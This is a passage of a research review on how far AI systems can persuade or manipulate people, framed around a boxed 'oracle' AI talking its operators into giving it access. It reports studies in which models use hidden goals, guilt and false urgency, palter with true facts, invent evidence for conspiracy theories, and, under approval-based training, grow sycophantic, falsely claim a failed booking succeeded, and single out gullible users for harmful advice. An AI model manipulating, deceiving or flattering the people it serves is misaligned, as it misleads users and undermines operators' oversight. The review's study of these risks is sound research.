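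Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. This fading matters a great deal for elections, where voters may forget a spring conversation by autumn. It offers much less protection when one decision is enough, because a health official could connect the pharmacy feed the same afternoon, long before the effect fades.

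### Manipulative tactics and hidden goals

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues counted facts. Their nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. About a third of the participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that was instructed to pursue a hidden goal with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Another third talked to a version that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to invent information or deceive anyone. The rest read cards that argued for one side. The cards are a demanding baseline because comparing against them measures only what a conversation adds to one-sided information.

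Another language model then searched the public-policy conversations for eight kinds of tactic. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the version given only a hidden goal. The lower figure shows that a model may use fear or guilt to reach a goal even if nobody suggests those tactics. It doesn't show how often the model would do so in ordinary use, where it has no hidden goal.

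The manipulative version gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other version, but mostly had no more influence. On public policy, both versions did better than the cards at strengthening opinions, reversing them, and getting people to agree to sign a petition, with no detectable difference between the two versions. On finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening what people already believed, but no better at changing their minds or getting them to invest a bonus. On health, only the manipulative version changed people's minds more often than the cards did, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

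Appeals to fear or guilt may even have backfired. People were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it used these tactics, and more likely where it disparaged other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These correlations are weak, and they could arise because the model appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

The version with only a hidden goal was often just as persuasive, and more than nine in ten of its replies contained none of the eight tactics. A safeguard that scanned an oracle's answers for threats and guilt trips would therefore catch crude attempts but miss much of the influence. It is unclear whether that influence counts as manipulation. Google DeepMind's definition of rational persuasion requires transparent goals as well as sound reasons. If the ministry's machine secretly favoured imports and told the official only facts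 that supported them, the official would have good reasons to consider but would not know why the machine had picked those facts and left out others.

### Conspiracy theories and misleading truths

If people could tell good evidence from bad, an AI could more easily lead them towards the truth than away from it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked to a model that argued for or against the theory. The researchers used no control group because earlier trials had found that people who talk to an AI about something else barely change their minds. In the first three experiments, about nine in ten of the theories were false.

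One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave them made-up evidence, their confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and their confidence fell to 10%.

That was an extreme case, but the averages are also large:

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | False claims when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
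|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | 26.5% | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% | −25.3 |

All of the models were allowed to lie except the GPT-4o version told to be accurate. On average, GPT-4o moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it, but arguing for the truth produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

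In the same experiment, people also rated the misleading model as more informative and less adversarial than the one that corrected them, and their trust in AI rose more. This may be because they had chosen theories they found half-plausible, and the misleading model agreed with them. An operator's satisfaction with an oracle is therefore a poor guide to whether its answers are true.

Asking GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds but barely affected its success at debunking them. Part of the reduction came from the conversations, about 15% of the total, in which the model failed to promote the theory at all. In many of these, the model began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in it fell by an average of 14 points.

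In the other 85%, the model still had nearly two-thirds of the effect of standard GPT-4o. It did this largely by paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. The model could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Checking an oracle's answers sentence by sentence would not catch this. Giving the oracle less room to choose what to mention would help, as in the designs that return a single probability or a choice from a fixed list.

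A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories it was instructed to promote, so belief in them fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this kind of misuse. But instructing or training a model to be accurate mainly protects against people who want to misuse an honest model. An AI trying to get out of its box would have no reason to follow an instruction to be accurate.

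The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured the persuasiveness of 19 models on over 76,000 people. Hackenburg, who worked on that study, says in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* that the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A developer who trained a model only to persuade might therefore make it less truthful without intending to.

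The most reassuring result from Costello and colleagues is that corrections worked. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims left people nearly 6 points less convinced of the theory than they were at the start. However, the researchers knew the model had misled people, and they corrected the false claims within minutes. Operators would first have to discover that an answer was misleading, and by then they might have acted on it.

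### Catching the AI in a mistake

Operators who use the same oracle every day might learn when to distrust it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, looked for such learning over a ten-question quiz. The 888 quiz takers chose between two answers to each question and earned money for correct ones. Some worked alone. The others had a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive to persuade them. The partner argued for the right answer on about half the questions and the wrong answer on the rest.

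People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When a partner argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62.4% with a human partner and 55.1% with Claude. When the partner argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78.0% with a human and 82.4% with Claude.

The group that worked alone shows that a raw success rate can overstate an AI's influence. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer Claude was promoting 45.7% of the time, but people working alone answered incorrectly about 30% of the time, so Claude's effect was about 15 percentage points. The 65.4% in the warden trial would need a similar correction, though nobody knows how large.

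Claude's advantage over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first quiz question and shrank by roughly one point per question. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also looked at people who had remained at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. These people went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before that happened and 60.5% afterwards. The same pattern did not appear with human partners, which counts against the explanation that people who spot mistakes are simply harder to persuade. A second model, DeepSeek v3, lost influence in much the same way.

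This is good evidence that people can learn to discount an unreliable AI, but the quiz made this unusually easy to learn. Claude argued for a wrong answer half the time, and on some questions the quiz takers already knew the right one. If an oracle answered 999 routine questions accurately and gave a misleading answer to one important question, its operators would have almost no chance to learn to discount it. They would have learned to trust it instead, and as Sotala points out, people check a system less when it has a good record.

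### How much the AI needs to know about its listener

Premise 2 holds that the AI models its readers well enough to predict how they will respond. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a language model can be persuasive without doing this very well. In their game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The listener starts with only some of the facts and prefers a different proposal. Revealing two particular facts would win the listener over, but revealing everything would lead the listener to the third proposal. A good persuader therefore has to find out what the listener knows and cares about, then choose what to reveal.

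At first, the listener was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's model o3 won 65% of games when it could see what the program knew and valued, but only 6% when it had to ask. Human persuaders won 22% when they could see this information and 29% when they had to ask. When they had to ask, people asked the program about six questions per game and revealed only two or three facts, while o3 asked nearly five questions and revealed about five facts. This suggests that o3 made less use of the answers.

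Listing facts was often enough to persuade human listeners. When people played the listener with preferences that the researchers had assigned, o3 won 51% of the games in which it had to find out those preferences for itself, and human persuaders won 34%, though that difference could be due to chance. In these games o3 revealed more than twice as many facts as the human persuaders, and it asked less than once every two games what the listener knew or wanted. Given what they had heard, the listeners never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the one the simple program would have picked, and in about a fifth of games they chose a better one.

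If presenting many generic facts persuades most people, keeping an oracle ignorant of its operators protects them less than its designers might hope. Resetting it after every answer or running it in a simulated world would stop it from learning about a particular official, but it might not need that knowledge to persuade them. However, these samples are small, and more capable models have since overtaken o3 and may be better at asking questions.

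Knowing about the listener may still help an AI. When listeners had their own preferences, o3 won 43% of games without information about them and 94% with it. However, these figures come from only 41 games, and the difference is weaker under a different analysis.

Direct tests of personalisation have had mixed results. Wachowiak and colleagues gave their model some participants' personality scores and their experience with programming, chatbots and investing. This made no significant difference, but the estimates ranged from 19 points worse to 20 points better depending on the decision, so the trial was too small to show whether personalisation matters. They cite one earlier experiment in which GPT-4 argued more persuasively when it knew basic facts about its opponent, and another in which similar information did not help it write better political messages. According to Akbulut and colleagues,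 the trial of 19 models found that personalisation had only small effects, while the amount of factual information had much larger ones.

All of these tests gave a model a short profile of a stranger. An oracle that had answered one official's questions for a year would have far more information about that official, including which of its arguments had worked before.

### Whether people argue back less

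Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages, such as 294 words delivered in under a second, may have given participants less opportunity to think of objections than the shorter, slower messages of human persuaders. If so, the AI persuaded people partly by overloading their reasoning, which is closer to manipulation than to good advice.

So far this is only a suggestion, and the follow-up gives it little support. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the suggestion were right, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. But the share of the original effect that remained was at least as large for the AI, about 14% compared with 5%.

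Arguing back may not protect users much. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports on a study of 72 professionals at the Boston Consulting Group who tried to check GPT-4's answers during a problem-solving task. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model defended its answers. Walsh recommends checking answers outside the conversation and using separate AI systems as judges. That advice would also suit an operator, who might otherwise ask the oracle to justify a suspicious answer.

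### From paid volunteers to operators

The consultants are the participants in these studies who most resemble trained operators. Nearly everyone else was a paid volunteer who had signed up online for a conversation and had no duty to resist persuasion. An operator could have training, standing orders and colleagues to consult. Experience with AI may also help, since Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade and that people who trusted AI were easier to persuade. A project might therefore want operators who know these systems well but don't particularly trust them, although working with a reliable oracle every day would tend to make them trust it.

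The stakes were also small. Participants could lose at most a bonus of a few pounds, and those in the file-access task were presumably not handing over their own documents. Higher stakes would probably make people more careful, but they could also give an AI more ways to persuade them, since the health official might have lives to save and very little time. In the quiz, a modest financial incentive to be right did not stop people from being misled, but no trial has tested anything like the responsibility of guarding a dangerous machine.

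In all of these trials that measured a model's influence, the researchers gave the model its goal. They tested premise 3 by measuring what happens when a capable model tries to change somebody's mind. Whether a model would try without being told to falls under premise 1 and depends on what its training rewarded.

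## Training experiments: what models learn when people judge their answers

Developers can train a model to mislead people without meaning to. Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the health ministry's oracle learned this way, one round might go as follows:

1. The official writes that antibiotic stocks look fine, which is wrong, and asks for a forecast. The model drafts several answers. Some agree with the official and some correct the mistake.
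2. A person compares the answers and picks the best.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict what people will prefer, and gives each new answer a score.
4. Training changes the model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

When a model is trained on people's ratings, no step checks its answers against the facts. If a confident tone, a made-up figure or a compliment raises the ratings, training reinforces it just as it would reinforce a correct forecast. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model learns to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong.

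*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. In the paper's idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the training pushes for high scores, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time (odds of 3 to 2), the standard reward model scores it higher by log 1.5, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. With the raters' preference fixed at 60%, a model that agreed with the official's mistake 20% of the time before training would do so 27% of the time if β is 1, 65% if β is 5, and 94% if β is 10. In this idealised version, a model that never agreed before training would still never agree afterwards, because multiplying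 a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring of several new answers, generating more answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. So human feedback can push a model towards the truth or away from it, depending on the question.

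They conjecture that the problem is worse when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief tends to prefer answers that repeat it. An official who graded an oracle's answers to their own questions would be in that position. Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture.

### Learners that change their users

Concern about this kind of incentive predates chatbots. A news site's recommendation system can become more accurate by getting better at predicting clicks or by making readers more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built small artificial tests to find out when a learner takes the second route.

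In one test, a program forecast two random numbers each round. The best forecast for both was zero, but forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. With ordinary training, the program learned to forecast zero for both. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often gave up accuracy on one number to make the other easier to predict, although the measure of accuracy had not changed. This supports Hudson's warning that selecting models by their track record can favour those that steer what they predict.

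Another experiment is relevant to oracles rewarded only for their current answer. A learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always increased the immediate reward but reduced the next round's reward. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the immediate reward, so it should always have defected. Yet with a common method called Q-learning, and no selection between learners, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it tended to cooperate in rounds where earlier cooperation had already raised the reward. Q-learning then credited the current move for that increase. Counting only the immediate reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will behave short-sightedly.

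Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Seeing an article on a topic made simulated readers more interested in that topic, and readers who disliked what they saw tended to leave. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also caused larger and faster changes in readers' interests and in who stayed. Moving each learner between copies of its environment, so that another learner benefits from any steering, largely solved the problem in the two simple tests but not on the news site. The researchers had built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the results are evidence about incentives, not about how easily real readers change.

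### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model better or only more convincing. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. All earned more for judging correctly.

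After training, people approved more of the models' work, but the work was hardly more accurate. They also accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
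| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The story model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. One of its incorrect programs passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for a program from the untrained model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

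Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast serious doubt on the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found that the code had cut each story to 482 tokens (fragments of words), about a tenth of the average length. In roughly 87% of cases, the shortened story did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story. The trained model could not learn to answer correctly, and its reward could not reflect whether its answers were correct. Wen's team replied that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other sources of information.

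Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both networks the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they left out part of the story again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little but did not become less accurate. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the part with human judges. The programming result may hold up better, since the code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions.

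The story experiment is therefore poor evidence about well-run RLHF. It is closer to an operator asking an oracle a question whose answer nobody can check, although the oracle, unlike the model in the experiment, might know the answer. Neither team ran the most useful test for that case, in which the model has the whole story and the judge does not.

### Picking out the users who can be swayed

Carroll accepts that approval can reward manipulation, and had already helped lead a study of it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models simulating users.

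In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy scenario, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted support for plans involving them and rewarded it for agreeing.

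The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give it to those users while still giving the others sensible advice. It identified the 2% from background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It also targeted users when the descriptions did not reveal gullibility, so it only needed some clue that correlated with the ratings. This is the best experimental support here for premise 2, that an AI models its readers well enough to predict their responses, and nobody had instructed the model to do so.

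Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed in standard safety training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. Second, they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. That helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy could not distinguish the chatbot that targeted 2% of users from the original.

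The obvious weakness is that no real people took part. We don't know whether even 2% of real users would reward such advice, though the idea isn't far-fetched. The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a related pattern in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1. They trained the models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, while instructing them to stay truthful. Harmful content, such as false product claims and disinformation, increased in nine out of ten comparisons. Some of the increases sound larger than they are. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, but only from 1.66% to 4.79%. With the same training, the Llama model's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions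 56.2% of the time, so its success with simulated customers carried over at least a little to human ones.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model excessively flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

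OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not require a sycophancy test before release. Its test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released it anyway. A trial that measures approval is badly suited to catching sycophancy, since a flattering model should do well in it.

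The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test that isolates the effect of the ratings. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker had compared the model's hidden instructions before and after the reversal and found wording that might have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI's first fix was to edit those instructions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted. The company's specification tells the model not to be sycophantic.

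Meta ran a cleaner test of training on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a reply with a heart, which they did for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had. With real users, a small weight increased hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. The replies became more cheerful, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. These farewells seem harmless, but they were a way to get more hearts without improving the answers.

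### Flattery in newer models

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the sources of sycophancy, which they distinguished from agreeing with a user who was right. In three large collections of human ratings, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one only slightly more often than it was less agreeable, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Much of this gap came from cases in which agreement was appropriate, and its size depended heavily on who was rating. When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, raters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in a project designed to gather diverse values favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3.

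This weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people like flattery. But even a weak preference can still matter if training amplifies it enough, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these ratings.

Shapira and colleagues suggest relying more on explicit rules or AI judges, which need not inherit the raters' biases, but that may not be enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble. Small models trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress them.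 Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

They also measured sycophancy in 14 released models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which now have successors. On questions designed to tempt a model into agreeing, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. This suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy a great deal, at least on tests of this kind. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% for the most open-minded users. The users were synthetic, so the figures are useful for comparing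 models and conditions but do not show how often real users encounter flattery.

Developers have several ways to reduce sycophancy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from 2026, reports that changes to a model's prompt or internal activity can increase or decrease it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the ministry example, a penalty of log 1.5, or about 0.41, would keep agreement at 20% however strong the training was. They have not tested their version in a full training run, though an earlier experiment with a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty also requires someone to know which beliefs are false. That is easy for trivia questions, but people would consult an oracle mainly about things they did not know.

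### Approval as an oracle's reward

Limiting an oracle to answers does not remove any of this pressure if its reward is the reader's approval. If the minister already favours rationing, even an oracle that can say only "imports" or "rationing" can earn a better rating by naming rationing. The low-bandwidth design leaves this incentive to please in place unless the reward depends on how good the choice turns out to be.

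Withholding information about the operator would make it harder for an oracle to tailor manipulation to that person. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge it, so it can learn only tactics that work on people in general. Resetting an oracle after each question and giving it no profile of the operator would limit it similarly, though it could still use general tactics such as false confidence.

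A better remedy is to reward something other than approval. The counterfactual oracle does this by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads, and consequence-invariant training would exclude readers' reactions from the reward altogether.

These experiments support a mild version of premise 1, since training on approval produced models that chose answers for the reactions they would get. They are not evidence that a model would plan to gain access. The booking chatbot lied because lies had earned good ratings in two-turn conversations, and no model in these studies had anything to gain from leaving a box. An oracle might learn to ask for a live feed of pharmacy orders if officials gave higher ratings to answers that included such requests. That habit would be worth stopping, but the oracle could learn it without having any preference about what happened after the rating.

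Some of the chatbots' written reasoning looks like scheming. Williams and colleagues found passages in which the therapy chatbot justified deceiving vulnerable users for their own good. They caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. More consistently, the chatbot found excuses for whatever training had rewarded. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Denison and colleagues designed training to test whether models would progress from flattery to tampering with their own reward. This happened only very rarely. When Williams and colleagues extended their own training to conversations of up to ten turns, it became unstable and did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour than training on one or two turns. They blame the training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

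## Evidence from use outside the laboratory

In the controlled trials, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it, whereas people using a chatbot at home pick the topic and can change it or close the window. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how far an assistant can persuade people under conditions closer to home use.

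They built a general-purpose assistant resembling ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Everyone used an ordinary version for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
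- 1,106 people kept the ordinary version.
- 632 people kept the ordinary version and, at the end, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

The assistant with hidden instructions had to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. It could then add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up easily.

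Eight weeks of quiet argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the shift would have been about 1 percentage point from the quiet arguments and about 21 from the open conversation.

### Why eight weeks did so little

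Velez and colleagues give two reasons: the assistant rarely had an opening to raise basic income, and a passing remark is much weaker than a whole conversation. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks only a third of people had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but four in ten people still never saw a mention. When the assistant raised basic income, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

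The lack of openings accounts for roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and everything else for a factor of about five. Assigning people to the slanted assistant raised the share who met its arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people who met them, which is still only a fifth of 0.36. The third of participants with the most predicted openings met more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further.

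Timing may explain part of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some of the quiet arguments were weeks old. Among people who had an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of encountering the arguments was 0.14. The researchers did not plan this comparison, and people with a recent opening may differ from the rest. They also cancelled a follow-up survey, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

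People with the slanted assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company seeking larger effects would have to slant its assistant more strongly, and would risk exposure and lose customers. That is plausible, but in this experiment people used and trusted the slanted assistant about as much as the ordinary one.

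### What is different for an operator

A health official whose ministry must respond to an antibiotic shortage cannot avoid the topic. If the ministry's oracle favoured imports, every question about the shortage would give it a chance to promote them. Its answer would be the main subject of the conversation, and the official would have to decide whether to act on it.

A pilot study from the same project comes closer to this situation. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They instructed the assistant to give some people a favourable picture of social media and others a balanced one. The difference between the two groups therefore measures what a slant adds to a discussion people would have had anyway.

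| What people experienced | Topic | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks with the quietly slanted assistant | Basic income | 0.034 |
| The same, estimated for those who met its arguments | Basic income | 0.068 |
| A paid discussion with a slanted assistant | Social media | 0.168 |
| The same, three weeks later | Social media | 0.101 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | Basic income | 0.36 |

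The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that the main result understates the risk to an operator, who would be in much the same position as the people in the pilot. However, the pilot measured opinions rather than decisions, and its participants were paid volunteers, not trained operators.

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it by auditing its answers. A ministry could send the same questions to several models and compare the replies. This would work well for detecting a hidden instruction added to an otherwise neutral model. If the slant came from training, there might be no neutral version to compare against, and a disagreement between two models would not show which one was slanted.

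### The dispute over laboratory results

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive effects of AI seen in experiments are missing from politics. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and only 1.7% replied. Between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters contacted. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject drew much engagement from real audiences.

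The advertising figures are poor evidence about conversation, because people don't converse with an advertisement, even one generated by AI. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsiest. The text-message campaign is more informative, because most voters ignored the chatbot before it could persuade them.

Tadepalli calls the laboratory version "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention, treat the AI as a trustworthy source, and probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also thinks that getting attention is the main difficulty, and that changing a view somebody already holds is harder still. Simon expects these difficulties to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future.

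The eight-week experiment can help test these explanations because the researchers randomly assigned people to quiet or open persuasion. Both groups should have started with equally firm beliefs, so weak beliefs cannot explain why one group moved ten times as far as the other. Weak beliefs could still make both effects larger than they would be in the general public. The researchers enrolled 4,423 of the 4.97 million voters they invited, fewer than one in a thousand.

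Trust also explains little. Participants trusted the assistant somewhat more after four weeks of ordinary use, but its quiet arguments still had little effect. The arguments moved people who trusted the assistant by 0.060 and people who didn't by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Sustained attention is the best of the three explanations. People who spent a whole conversation on the subject changed their views a lot, while those who came across an argument in passing barely changed theirs.

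*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to argue with them. The accounts changed minds at a higher rate than about 98% of users. Some of them lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. So AI can be very persuasive outside a laboratory, at least among people who have asked for counterarguments. Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and an average professional.

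Operators are more like those forum users than like voters who ignore a text message, because reading the oracle's answers is their job. The lack of visible effects on elections is therefore only weak evidence that operators would be safe from manipulation.

Evidence from use outside the laboratory is more reassuring about oracles that serve the public. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and only one in ten thousand asked for a voting recommendation. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news, which would make lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion difficult. Even so, a shift of one percentage point could decide a close election.

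### How often people hand over their judgement

An AI doesn't have to win an argument if people ask it to decide for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A Claude model rated the conversations for three risks:

- The user could come away with false beliefs about reality.
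- The user could let the AI make moral judgements for them.
- The user could let the AI take decisions or actions that ought to express the user's own values.

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. False beliefs were the most common severe risk, at 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

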